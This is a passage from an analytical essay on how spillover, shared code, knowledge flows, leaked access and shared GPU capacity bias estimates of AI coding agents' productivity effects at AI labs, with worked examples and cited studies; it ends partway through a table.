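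Those who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, against 173 minutes for the others. Individual times varied so much that a gap of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.56). In a second analysis, which adjusted for the first developer's skill in Java, people who inherited code from habitual AI users were an estimated 12.5% faster, with a 95% interval from 45% faster to 32% slower. On CodeHealth, an automated score from 1 to 10 for how easy code is to maintain, the finished solutions averaged 8.49 and 8.44, also not a significant difference. The AI assistants had a much clearer effect on their users, whose median time in the first phase was 30.7% shorter.

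If the 12.5% benefit is real, inherited code helps waiting teams and makes the estimate of the tools' effect too low. But the interval also includes harm large enough to make the estimate too high. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to detect even a medium-sized effect.

The design also leaves out several things that matter in a lab. Each participant inherited a single feature in an application of about 2,000 lines, and the researchers handed on only solutions that passed the acceptance tests, which filtered out many defects. They assigned the second developers at random but not the first, who chose whether to use AI. The tools date from late 2024, before agents that work largely on their own were common. Such agents may make very large additions more common. One participant in the study used AI to add 10,788 lines to the application, and although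 the code scored well for maintainability, the next developer would have far more of it to read.

Longer studies of whole projects are less reassuring. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 open-source repositories that began using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, at different dates between January 2024 and March 2025. It matched these with 1,380 similar repositories that did not adopt Cursor, and used Borusyak and colleagues' estimator, which avoids forbidden comparisons. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, then the gain disappeared. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30% and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%, and both measures of quality stayed worse.

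Much of this happened because the projects had more code. After allowing for size, He and colleagues still found complexity about 9% higher with Cursor. That may partly explain why their results look worse than those of Borg and colleagues, who studied individual changes rather than months of accumulated growth. He and colleagues also found that more complex code slowed later work, though complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel Cursor's benefit. They suspect that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

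In a lab's shared repository, extra complexity from AI-written code would slow early and waiting teams alike, so comparing them would overstate the tools' benefit. He et al. could detect this slowdown because their treated and untreated projects had separate code.

This affects how to interpret the evidence from Microsoft, where the gain did not fade. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, two command-line agents, in early January 2026. They predicted what these engineers would have produced without the agents, based on the output of colleagues who never used either one. Over the next four months, the users merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The estimate was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

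Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that newer tools may explain why their result differs from the Cursor study. Shared code is another possible explanation. Their method usefully removes anything that affects users and non-users alike, such as holidays and company-wide deadlines, but it also removes any slowdown that agent-written code causes for both groups. The estimate could therefore stay at 24% even if everyone's work became harder, and it could equally leave out a gain from better shared tools. Their placebo test, which used a false rollout date of October 2025 and correctly found no effect, can't detect either problem because the agents had barely begun to spread by then. The size of either problem depends on how much code the two groups share, and many Microsoft engineers work on unrelated products.

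Open-source projects can also abandon a disappointing tool more easily than a company can, and they often test less and review code less systematically. A lab might therefore keep its speed gains for longer and accumulate less bad code. But most labs would be replacing an older AI tool, not introducing their first. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) studied open-source projects that began accepting pull requests from autonomous agents. Projects with no visible earlier AI use made 36% more commits. Those that had already used AI code editors made only 3% more, indistinguishable from zero, yet their code complexity rose by 43%. This second group resembles a lab more closely, but it has only 117 projects, and their complexity had begun to diverge from the comparison projects' two months before the agents arrived.

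The quality of the shared code also depends on the agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares code from five coding agents in real projects and finds that, on several measures, the agents differ more from one another than from people. Anthropic's staff disagree about Claude, but many judge that its code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. A lab that measures the spillover from one model therefore cannot assume that the spillover from the next will have the same size or even the same sign.

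### Why the spillover accumulates

A lab can withdraw the agent quickly, but the code people wrote with it stays in the repository. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) points out that developers have to maintain AI-generated files long after merging them. In the earlier model, spillover depended only on p, the share of other teams that have the tool now. With shared code, it also depends on what those teams have built since they got it.

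Suppose the example lab gives the agent to five more teams each month. The agent adds 20 experiments a month to a team's own output. Each month, every team with the agent also merges improvements that permanently raise every team's output by 0.1 experiments a month. After six months, the lab withdraws the agent from everyone.

| Month | Teams with the agent | Waiting team's output | Early team's output | Difference |
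| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 5 | 100.5 | 120.5 | 20 |
| 3 | 15 | 103 | 123 | 20 |
| 6 | 30 | 110.5 | 130.5 | 20 |
| 7 (agent withdrawn) | 0 | 110.5 | 110.5 | 0 |

By month six, a waiting team's output is 10.5 experiments above what it would be if nobody had ever had the agent. The team still has no access, but its output is no longer a measure of work without the agent. Comparing early and waiting teams gives a difference of 20 experiments every month, which leaves out the growing gain from shared improvements. That gain can't be calculated from the share of teams with the agent either. A lab that gave the agent to 30 teams at once would have the same share after one month as this lab has in month six, but its shared improvements would be worth only 3 experiments per team.

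Switching the tool off in month seven does not restore the original conditions. The early teams lose 20 experiments a month, but every team keeps the other 10.5, so the drop understates the agent's whole effect. Statisticians use the term "carryover" for an effect that outlasts the treatment, and it also affects comparisons of the same person at different times. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50% more when they used it on five days or more. If tools that an engineer built with the agent in one week also speed up work the next, the weeks without the agent are more productive than they would otherwise be, and the estimates are too low.

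Real improvements don't last forever, since teams replace old code, and problems accumulate too. The benefits and problems may appear at different times. Faster tests help on the day of the merge, while a tangled library causes trouble months later when somebody has to change it. The spillover could therefore start out positive and turn negative, and a comparison that lasted only a few weeks would measure only the positive part.

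### Measuring exposure from the dependency graph

To find out which waiting teams the shared code affects most, the lab could use its dependency graph, a map of which pieces of software rely on which others. For each component, the analyst multiplies the share of a waiting team's work that relies on the component by the share of the component's code that early teams have written with the agent. The sum of these products is the team's exposure.

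A waiting team might do half its work with the training library, 30% with the data loader and 20% with its own code. If early teams used the agent to write 60% of the training library and 20% of the data loader, the team's exposure is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. A team that builds evaluation software and relies on each of these components for a tenth of its work has an exposure of 0.08. If the first team's output grows faster than the second's and nothing else explains it, the difference is evidence of positive spillover.

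The measure depends on accurate records of which code AI wrote. Anthropic acknowledges gaps in its system for attributing code to Claude, and Agarwal and colleagues had to infer which agent wrote a pull request from clues such as account and branch names. Lines of code are also a weak guide to importance, since a 20-line change that speeds up the tests might matter more than a 10,000-line module with no users. The measure counts helpful and harmful code equally, so an analysis could find no relation between exposure and output because large gains and losses cancel out.

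Spillover can also pass through indirect dependencies. Xu and colleagues cite research on 600 popular Python packages in which weaknesses in one package spread to others through their dependencies. An analyst who counts only direct dependencies will miss this, but following every chain may show that almost everything in the lab depends on everything else. Dependencies also change during the rollout, as waiting teams adopt libraries that early teams have built. The analyst should therefore use each team's dependencies from before the first wave, so that the tool cannot influence them.

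The dependency graph doesn't show who reviews whose code, but the lab could use a measure from Murphy-Hill and colleagues. They recorded which engineers had exchanged at least three reviews before the rollout, then tracked what share of each engineer's review partners used the agent. They wanted to explain who adopts the tool, but this share could also indicate who is likely to receive more code to review.

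Neither measure helps when a change affects everyone equally. All 40 teams in the example lab run the same tests, so they are equally exposed to the faster version, and the lab can't estimate its effect by comparing more exposed teams with less exposed ones. Unless the lab keeps a separate copy of the codebase for the waiting teams, it has to examine the change itself. It could find in the test logs the day the run time fell from 30 minutes to 20, but not how many experiments the saved time made possible.

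## Ideas, working methods and help that pass between colleagues

Much of what researchers learn from one another goes unrecorded, unlike changes to shared code, which are kept in the repository. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, recall a study that Kelley and Caplan began at Bell Labs in 1986 to learn why some of the staff did so much better than others. They found that the best performers had built networks of colleagues with whom they traded ideas and help, though they had expected to find greater cognitive ability. Members of such a network who learn something with a new tool can pass it on to the rest.

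### Results and ideas

Suppose an early team uses the agent to test forty versions of a data filter in a week and finds that none helps. After the team reports this at the weekly research meeting, three waiting teams drop their plans to try the same filter, which saves them weeks of work even though they haven't used the agent.

The lab's monthly count of experiments would not show this. If the three teams spend the saved time on other experiments, their totals stay the same even though they make faster progress. If they run fewer experiments, their totals fall, and the agent looks more effective than it is. A good measure of research progress would show the waiting teams' gains and so make the agent look less effective than it is. When ideas spread between teams, the direction of the error therefore depends on what the lab measures.

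Ideas can also deliver most of their value before the rollout is complete. If the lab has 100 promising ideas, and each team with the agent tests 10 of them at random and tells everyone the results, then 20 teams will together test about 88 of the ideas (1 − 0.9²⁰), and all 40 teams will test about 98.5. Halfway through the rollout, the waiting teams already know almost everything they would learn from a full rollout, so comparing them with the early teams misses nearly all of this benefit.

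Researchers can look for such spillover by dropping the comparison-group members with the closest links to users. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) does this for researchers in the social and behavioural sciences. After excluding comparison authors who, before the treatment began, had links to authors who later wrote with AI, it estimates that AI assistance raised productivity by about 20% in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 81% in 2025. Excluding comparison authors with such a link at any time in the study raises the estimates to 25%, 51% and 88%.

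One would expect larger estimates if the excluded authors had been gaining from their colleagues' use of AI. But authors with no such links may also differ in other ways, and they can still read what AI-assisted writers publish. According to the paper, the exercise does not bound the size of any spillover. A lab could exclude its best-connected waiting teams in the same way, though this might leave few teams.

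### Working methods copied onto older tools

Most waiting teams already have an older AI tool. When an early team works out good instructions for the new agent, or a good way to split a project into tasks that an agent can finish, the waiting teams can try the same thing with their older tool. Some of these methods will work, but instructions that rely on the agent working alone for hours probably won't.

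Suppose early teams run 20 more experiments a month after getting an AI agent, and 5 of those come from a way of splitting up tasks that works just as well with the old tool. Once the waiting teams copy the method, the gap shrinks to 15. If the early teams discovered the method only because they had the agent, the agent's effect on them is still 20 and the comparison understates it. If somebody would have thought of it anyway, the agent's effect is only 15 and the comparison is correct.

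There is little direct evidence on how far copied prompts improve other people's work. In the closest experiment on working methods, *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020) randomly paired sales agents at a large call centre. They encouraged some pairs to discuss their sales techniques in short, structured meetings, gave others incentives to raise their joint sales, and did both with a third set.

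Sandvik and colleagues found that workers who were encouraged to seek advice in the meetings sold over 15% more on average, and that the gain lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Workers with high-performing partners gained the most. Incentives alone raised sales only during the experiment, and adding them to the meetings made little further difference. The lasting gain suggests that workers had learned something rather than just tried harder for a while.

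In the example lab, 15% of a waiting team's February output would be 13.5 experiments, more than the rise of 9 that the lab observed. Spillover of that size is possible only if the waiting teams would otherwise have declined. A lab should also expect less than this by default, because the sales agents could have talked to each other before the experiment and evidently had not done so enough. Sandvik says in Tulane's Freeman School's *Is working remotely an obstacle to knowledge exchange?* that shared spaces aren't always enough and that managers need to intervene deliberately. A lab that holds weekly demonstrations of the new agent, open to everyone, is intervening in this way, which probably helps research but weakens the comparison between early and waiting teams.

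### Help from colleagues and experts

Early teams may also stop asking for help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes signs of this. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that weren't working, and attendance fell during 2026. One team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people.

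This is evidence that help is changing, but it doesn't measure spillover, which would be the effect of that change on the output of researchers without the agents. OpenAI does not report that effect. It also had no comparison group, and more reliable infrastructure or better documentation could have reduced the number of questions too.

Even its direction is uncertain, because it depends on what the experts do with any time they no longer spend helping early teams. Suppose the example lab's experts give 80 hours of help a month, half to early teams and half to waiting teams, and each hour lets the team that receives it complete two more experiments. With the agent, the early teams need only 10 of their 40 hours.

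- If the experts spend the other 30 hours on the waiting teams, each of those 20 teams gets an extra hour and a half and completes 3 more experiments. The estimate of the agent's effect is then 3 too low.
- If the experts see a half-empty room and cancel the sessions, each waiting team loses two hours of help and 4 experiments. Each early team loses half an hour and 1 experiment. The gap between them grows by 3.

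If the experts instead use the time to fix the underlying problems, as the OpenAI team seems to have intended, early and waiting teams may both gain through shared infrastructure, and the gap between them may not change.

Requests for help also carry ideas in both directions. Chow and colleagues asked 248 knowledge workers to rate ten short workplace scenarios each, some of which involved AI. Participants were less inclined to seek a colleague's feedback when they imagined doing the task with AI, especially if the task was brainstorming. The reduction was smaller when colleagues could see the AI conversation in a shared workspace. Participants were reporting intentions in imagined situations, and people may behave differently at work. But if researchers on early teams do stop bringing half-formed ideas to friends on waiting teams, those friends will be interrupted less but also hear fewer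 ideas.

### When the tool changes who talks to whom

A field experiment points the other way. Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, studied 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some received an AI assistant customised with the firm's knowledge, while the others worked as usual. After three months, employees with the assistant had become significantly more central in the firm's networks, meaning they had more connections and exchanged knowledge more often. According to a secondary account, HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, they gained 7.8 collaboration connections on average, against 1.1 in the control group. For knowledge sharing, the gains were 5.2 and 0.8.

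It is unclear whether the experimenters randomised teams or people. One version of the abstract describes "randomly assigning 42 teams", while the revised version, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, has "randomly assigning members of 42 teams". The revised wording could mean that teammates were split between groups or that each team stayed together. If teammates were split, many control employees worked every day with someone who had the assistant.

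Either way, when an employee with the assistant starts to consult a colleague without it, both gain a connection. The control group's 1.1 may therefore include connections that exist only because other people had the assistant. Even one such connection violates the no-interference assumption for this outcome.

We can also roughly infer from the averages who connected with whom. If the groups were the same size and the counts cover only people in the experiment, growth in connections between the groups must have raised both averages equally. The controls gained an average of only 1.1 connections overall. So either most of the new connections were among treated employees, who had the assistant, or the controls gained connections to treated employees while losing connections to one another. HCL Review describes network maps in which the treated employees formed a denser core while the control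 networks changed little, which fits the first explanation better.

If the same thing happened in a lab, early teams would become more exposed to other early teams, but waiting teams would not. The comparison between them would then include part of the spillover and move closer to the full-rollout effect. A map of who worked together before the rollout would not show the change in exposure.

Büchsenschuss and colleagues also found that technical specialists became more sought after for their knowledge than generalists did. At OpenAI, by contrast, fewer people came to the experts. Perhaps an assistant that retrieves company documents helps people ask better questions, while a capable coding agent fixes the problem so they no longer need to ask. A trial described in Castro's *Generative AI and the Social Fabric of Organizations* may help explain the difference. It compares branches of a Ugandan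 bank with and without an AI tool to find out which kinds of help employees still need from peers and supervisors.

### How waiting teams react

Waiting teams know that other teams already have the AI tools. Some may work harder to show that they can keep up, and others may lose heart. In the example lab, if each waiting team completed 5 extra experiments in May out of rivalry, the estimated effect would be 16 instead of 21. If each completed 5 fewer because of discouragement, the estimate would be 26. Both reactions could occur in the same lab, and little is known about how strong they are inside AI developers.

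These reactions end when the last team gets the agent, unlike better ideas or help. They are therefore not part of the effect of full rollout and can only distort the estimate of it.

Postponement is more predictable, because a team that expects the agent in June has good reason to leave its most tedious coding until then. If each waiting team moves 6 experiments from May to June, comparing early and waiting teams in May overstates the agent's effect by 6 experiments per team. Comparing each waiting team's own output in May and June overstates it by 12, because May is 6 too low and June is 6 too high. Strictly speaking, this is anticipation rather than interference, since a team would do the same if no other team were getting the agent. Announcing start dates late would limit the problem, though researchers can often guess them.

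Researchers can also move between teams. A team of 25 that completes about 100 experiments a month loses about 4 when an average researcher leaves. If one researcher moves from each waiting team to an early team, where people average 5.2 experiments each, the gap between the groups grows by about 9 even though the agent has become no more useful. The distortion is greater if the best researchers move. The lab can avoid it by counting everyone's output under their pre-rollout team, but then some people counted in the waiting group have the agent.

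### Leaked access

A waiting researcher who uses the agent directly, by moving to an early team or borrowing a colleague's login, has leaked access. Spillover is what people gain or lose from other people's use. *Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference* (2025) makes the same distinction: giving the treatment to someone's peers can change whether that person takes it, and the peers' use can change that person's outcome. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a friend on an early team runs the agent on a waiting researcher's bug, the usage logs will show only the friend.

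The standard correction for leaked access is to divide the difference in average output between early and waiting teams by the difference in the share of researchers using the agent. Suppose a researcher's normal monthly output is 100 and using the agent adds 20. If 90% of researchers on early teams use it, their average rises by 18. If 20% of those on waiting teams also use it, their average rises by 4. The groups then differ by 14, and dividing that by the difference in use, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, recovers the 20.

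Economists call this an instrumental-variables estimate. If the agent helps some people more than others, the result is the average effect on compliers, the people who use it when their team has official access and not otherwise. The correction also depends on accurate records. If the logs show 5% of waiting researchers using the agent when 20% actually do, the lab will divide 14 by 0.85 and get 16.5.

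Suppose interference adds up to 10 to a researcher's gain, in proportion to the share of colleagues who use the agent. The direct effect is still 20, but the full-rollout effect is 30. The result of the correction then depends on which colleagues' use affects the researcher.

| Colleagues whose use matters | Share using it, early and waiting | Difference in output | Divided by 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
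| The whole lab | 0.55 and 0.55 | 14 | 20 |
| Half own team, half whole lab | 0.725 and 0.375 | 17.5 | 25 |
| Own team only | 0.9 and 0.2 | 21 | 30 |

The corrected number would be both the direct effect and the full-rollout effect if there were no interference. When there is interference, it may be either effect or something in between, and the calculation does not show which.

Owusu and Avila Márquez (2026), in *Causal Identification under Interference*, prove a general version of the top row. The correction still gives an average direct effect on compliers, however strong the interference, if one person's assignment carries no information about anyone else's. A lab that gives the agent to whole teams breaks this condition, because a researcher with official access has teammates who also have it. They also use a simulation based on temporary-agency workers in Tuscany to show how much such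 dependence can bias ordinary comparisons of treated and untreated people. The true direct effect on the chance of getting a permanent job was 18 percentage points. The estimate was correct on average when people took agency jobs independently, 1.2 points too high when entire postcodes did so together, and 15.8 points too high when a strong regional shock affected everyone's decision.

Kang and Keele (2018) prove in *Spillover Effects in Cluster Randomized Trials with Noncompliance* that, for trials that assign whole groups, the correction does not give the usual effect on compliers if there is spillover. *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (2020) finds that the correction generally gives a weighted combination of direct and spillover effects, with weights that add up to more than one. In the bottom row of the table, for instance, the 30 is the full direct effect plus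 the full spillover effect.

The correction also assumes that being assigned to wait affects output only through who uses the agent. Kang and Keele illustrate this with a trial of deworming drugs in Kenyan schools. If schools chosen for treatment had also improved their hygiene, the correction would have attributed the resulting fall in infections to the drugs. Rivalry and discouragement also break the assumption. If discouraged waiting teams produce 5 less, the difference of 14 becomes 19, and dividing by 0.7 turns the error of 5 into an error of about 7.

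### A trial with few equipped colleagues

In the largest workplace experiment of this kind, some workers got access they weren't meant to have, and there was very little opportunity for spillover. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. They gave a randomly chosen half a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, document and meeting software, and followed most of the workers for six months.

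Workers with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Some workers in the control group had obtained licences, and many people with licences rarely used them, so Dillon and colleagues also applied the instrumental-variables correction. They estimated that using Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. That may be too high, since the method counts any time saved by occasional users as if regular users had saved it. Time in meetings did not change significantly. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change their email habits on their own but need their colleagues' agreement to change how they hold meetings.

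To test this, Dillon and colleagues looked at each worker's closest colleagues, the people with whom that worker shared the most meetings, messages and documents. The median worker had one close colleague with a licence, or 11.9% of the group. The researchers split the sample at the median and estimated Copilot's effect in each half. Copilot saved 1.4 hours a week on email for workers with more licence holders among their close colleagues and 1.2 hours for the others. Documents with several authors were finished 54 hours sooner in the first group and 18 hours sooner in the second. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

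This is weak evidence against spillover, partly because Dillon and colleagues compared workers with and without a licence within each half. The split can therefore show whether Copilot is worth more to its user when colleagues have it too (c in the earlier model), but not what workers with and without a licence gain equally from their colleagues' licences (b). Firms also did not randomise how many colleagues with a licence each worker had, so workers in the two halves may do different kinds of work.

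The small share of colleagues with a licence is just as important. Even in the better-equipped half, only 37% of close colleagues had one on average, which Dillon and colleagues acknowledge may be too few to detect effects on whole teams. If b is 10 experiments a month, a team gains 5 from spillover when half of its colleagues have the tool, but only 1.2 when 11.9% do.

Benefits that require several people to have the tool would be even rarer. Suppose four people can stop taking notes and shorten their meeting only if they all have the assistant. If licences are spread at random, a licensed worker's three colleagues will all have one about 0.2% of the time at a saturation of 11.9%, and 12.5% of the time at 50%. A lab that has given its agent to half its staff could therefore see changes in shared habits that had almost no chance of appearing in the Microsoft trial.

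## Shared computing capacity

In the Microsoft trial, giving one worker a Copilot licence took nothing away from colleagues without one. An AI lab can't assume the same of a coding agent, because nearly every experiment needs time on the same expensive processors. If the agent helps one team run more experiments, other teams may get less processor time.

### How jobs share processors

Most AI experiments run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A researcher submits a job, such as a training run, and specifies how many GPUs it needs. The job waits in a queue until enough suitable GPUs are free, and then a program called a scheduler starts it. The lab can guarantee each team a certain number of GPUs, called its quota, and give some jobs priority over others. Some schedulers also stop less urgent jobs partway through and return them to the queue. *Queue-Theoretic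 Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (Kunkerkar, 2026) describes Kueue, a scheduler that does all of this and also lets teams borrow unused GPUs from other teams' quotas.

Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes three ways the research institute, which has about 150 researchers and thousands of GPUs, has allocated its computing capacity. At any moment, its researchers have requested two to three times as many GPUs as are available. Ai2's old system ranked jobs by priority, but eventually every job that ran had high priority. Some researchers also kept idle jobs running so that they would have GPUs when they needed to fix a bug. Ai2 then gave important projects sole use of some GPUs, but these stood idle whenever a project had nothing ready to run. It now gives each project a budget of GPU time.

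Agents also run on processors. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day, at the prices the company charges customers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000 worth. The research organisation's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. According to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, the value of this use has recently doubled about once a month. If agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, early teams leave less capacity for everyone else both by using agents and by running the experiments that the agents help them prepare.

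### When the pool is full

In one version of the example lab, the GPUs are always busy and can run 4,000 equal-sized experiments a month. The scheduler divides GPU time among teams in proportion to their requests. Before the rollout, all 40 teams request the same amount, so each completes 100 experiments a month.

Half the teams then get the agent and start to request 1.5 times as much computing capacity. The early teams now receive 60% of the capacity and the waiting teams 40%. Each early team completes 120 experiments and each waiting team 80, so the early teams have a 50% advantage. But the lab still completes 4,000 experiments, because the early teams gained only as many as the waiting teams lost, and the full-rollout effect is zero.

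| Share of teams with the agent | Early team | Waiting team | Early team's advantage | Lab total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | – | 100 | – | 4,000 |
| 5% | 146 | 98 | 50% | 4,000 |
| 50% | 120 | 80 | 50% | 4,000 |
| 95% | 102 | 68 | 50% | 4,000 |
| 100% | 100 | – | – | 4,000 |

Starting with a small pilot doesn't prevent spillover from distorting the comparison. When only two teams have the agent, each waiting team loses about 2 experiments a month, which nobody would notice, but the comparison still shows a 50% advantage for the teams with the agent.

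If the agent runs on the same GPUs, the true effect is negative. If each team's agent uses 0.5% of the pool and half the teams have one, there is capacity left for 3,600 experiments. Early teams complete 108 each and waiting teams complete 72, so the early teams' advantage is still 50%. After the full rollout, the agents use 20% of the pool and each team completes 80 experiments, 20 fewer than before the agent arrived. As before, counting experiments would miss any gain from choosing better ones.

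Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) produced the same pattern with real equipment in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*. Ten applications sent data over one link, each using either one connection or two. The link divides its capacity about equally among connections, so an application with two gets twice as much as an application with one. In every mix of the two groups, the applications using two connections were 100% faster than those using one. When all ten used two, they were no faster than when all ten used one, and they had to resend three times as large a share of their data. This increase did not appear in any of the comparisons because it affected both groups equally.

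The error can change direction during a rollout. Spang and colleagues also tested two methods of deciding how fast to send data. One appeared 150% faster than the other when few connections used it and 75% slower when most did. When every connection used the same method, the choice of method made no difference.

### When demand approaches capacity

If the GPUs are sometimes idle, extra experiments need not displace others, but they can delay them. The simplest model is a single machine that completes an average of 10 jobs a day when it has work. Jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, and the machine takes them in order of arrival. (Queueing theorists call this an M/M/1 queue.) The average time from submitting a job to getting the result, in days, is:

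1 / (jobs the machine can complete per day − jobs submitted per day)

Before the rollout, the teams submit 8 jobs a day, and a result takes half a day. Half the teams then get the agent and submit 25% more, 5 jobs a day instead of 4. Total demand rises to 9 jobs a day, and a result now takes a full day for early and waiting teams alike, because their jobs are in the same queue. Comparing the two groups would show that the early teams complete 25% more jobs and wait just as long for results, but it would not show that everyone waits half a day longer than before the rollout.

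| Share of teams with the agent | Jobs submitted per day | Average time to a result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 8 | 0.5 days |
| 25% | 8.5 | 0.67 days |
| 50% | 9 | 1 day |
| 75% | 9.5 | 2 days |
| 90% | 9.8 | 5 days |
| 100% | 10 | no steady state |

At full rollout, demand equals capacity. Because jobs arrive irregularly, the machine is sometimes idle and can never make up the lost time, so the average delay keeps growing until people give up and submit fewer jobs. A lab that checked for congestion after the first wave might reasonably conclude that there was hardly any, because the first ten teams to get the agent add only 4 hours to the average time. The next ten add 8 hours, and the third ten add a whole day.

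The table is too simple to predict delays in a real cluster. Jobs there need several GPUs and enough memory at the same time, GPUs come in different types, and jobs that the scheduler interrupts rejoin the queue. When Kunkerkar tested a standard queueing formula on Kueue, it overestimated waiting times by a factor of 2.3 to 18. Still, Kunkerkar shows that under certain assumptions the average wait is at most inversely proportional to the share of free capacity, which is how delay grows in the table.

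*Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) studies experiments in queues like this one, where a change in price affects how many customers join. It separates the price's direct effect on customers' decisions at a given queue length from its indirect effect through queue length. A comparison of early and waiting teams leaves out the indirect effect.

Li and colleagues also use the principle that, in many kinds of queue, the number of jobs completed depends only on how fast the machine works and how often it is idle. In the example, the machine is idle 20% of the time before the rollout and completes 8 jobs a day. When half the teams have the agent, it is idle 10% of the time and completes 9. An agent that only makes teams submit more jobs can raise the number completed only by filling idle time. The full pool in the first example had no idle time, so the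 total stayed at 4,000.

### How large the error can be

Farias, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Markovian Interference in Experiments*, calculate the error for a system with no queue, where customers leave if everything is taken. In the simplest case, there is one home to rent, and the treatment makes customers more likely to book it. Comparing treated customers with untreated ones counts the extra bookings, but not the later customers who find the home taken.

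For small effects, the comparison is too high by roughly the true effect multiplied by this ratio:

rate at which customers try to book / rate at which an occupied home becomes free

If the two rates are equal, the home is full half the time and the estimate is about twice the true effect. A treatment that makes each customer 10% more likely to book would then increase total bookings by only about 5%. If the home is full 80% of the time, the ratio is 4 and the estimate is about five times the true effect. The error is comparable in size to the true effect unless the home is nearly always empty.

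A lab with thousands of GPUs would not match these numbers, since a job can often use another GPU when one is busy, and most jobs wait instead of leaving. But the error would have the same cause, because the comparison counts a job for the team that ran it and leaves out any jobs that job kept from running.

Farias and colleagues propose an estimator that also counts the effect of each booking on later ones. For the 10% treatment in the half-full home, their formula gives a remaining error of about 2.5% of the true effect. To use a similar estimator, a lab would need records of how busy the cluster was when each job arrived and a reasonable model of what happened next. Its scheduler probably keeps those records.

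### Spare capacity and fixed quotas

With enough spare capacity, the error disappears, because early teams' extra jobs run on idle GPUs. Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024) make the same point about health programmes in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*. One of their examples is a Kenyan service whose staff contact tuberculosis patients who stop confirming that they have taken their medicine. With plenty of staff, patients do not delay one another, so there is no interference. With a fixed number of staff, the benefit per patient falls once enrolment passes a certain point. A coding agent that runs on a fixed number of chips could slow down in the same way as more teams get it, so it would be fastest for the first teams.

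A lab that looks only at average utilisation can overestimate its spare capacity, because a job can hold a GPU without keeping it busy, and nobody else can use that GPU in the meantime. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) examined a GPU cluster over ten days and found that only 29% of its GPU computing power was in use. Yet the median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that needed a single GPU and two days for jobs that needed several. Waiting times are therefore a better sign of congestion.

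Fixed quotas also remove the error, even in a full cluster. *Kant* (2025) describes a scheduler for large AI clusters and distinguishes two modes: isolated, where no team can exceed its quota, and shared, where teams can borrow what others leave unused. In isolated mode, an early team that submits more jobs only lengthens its own queue. If each team in the first example had a fixed quota of 100 experiments, the early teams would still complete 100 each, and the comparison would correctly show no effect.

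Shared mode can mislead a lab even if no waiting team loses anything. Suppose every team has a quota of 100 experiments but uses only 80. Half the teams get the agent and want to run 120, so they each borrow the 20 that a waiting team leaves unused. The waiting teams still complete 80, and the comparison shows a gain of 40 experiments per team. Once every team has the agent and wants 120, no team has unused quota to lend, so each completes 100. The gain from full rollout is therefore 20, half of what the comparison showed. Checking whether the waiting teams have slowed down would not reveal the problem.

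Separate computing budgets for early and waiting teams would prevent this spillover, but strict limits waste capacity. *DeepShare* (2026) studied a university cluster of 219 GPUs in which groups had fixed monthly quotas. Groups submitted jobs in bursts, mostly during the day, and used up their quotas. Their GPUs then stood idle until the next burst. Over one week, the cluster used an average of 19.8% of its computing power.

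### When early teams free capacity for others

The agent might make early teams use less of the pool rather than more, by catching bugs before a run starts or stopping a hopeless run early. The error then reverses, and the comparison makes the agent look less useful than it is.

Suppose bugs ruin a quarter of all runs in the same full pool of 4,000. Each team wants 90 useful results a month, so it requests 120 runs. Together the teams request 4,800 runs, and each gets 100, of which 75 are useful. Now the agent eliminates the bugs for half the teams, and those teams request only 90 runs each. Total requests fall to 4,200, still slightly more than the pool can handle. Each early team gets about 86 runs, all of them useful. Each waiting team gets about 114 runs, of which about 86 are useful.

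The agent has raised every team's output from 75 useful results to 86, so comparing early teams with waiting teams shows no effect. After the full rollout, each team will get all 90 results that it wants.

Spang and colleagues found an error of this kind at Netflix. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Netflix capped the data rate of its video streams to relieve crowded networks, which reduced its traffic by 25% in many countries. But when Netflix tested the cap on a random share of the traffic on a congested network, the capped streams received data 5% more slowly and had 5% longer delays, so the cap appeared to make congestion slightly worse.

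To find out why, Spang and colleagues used two links between Netflix and the same internet provider. Both links carried very similar traffic and became congested every evening. Over five days and about 14 million viewing sessions, they capped 95% of the traffic on one link and 5% on the other.

| Comparison | Difference in throughput |
| --- | --- |
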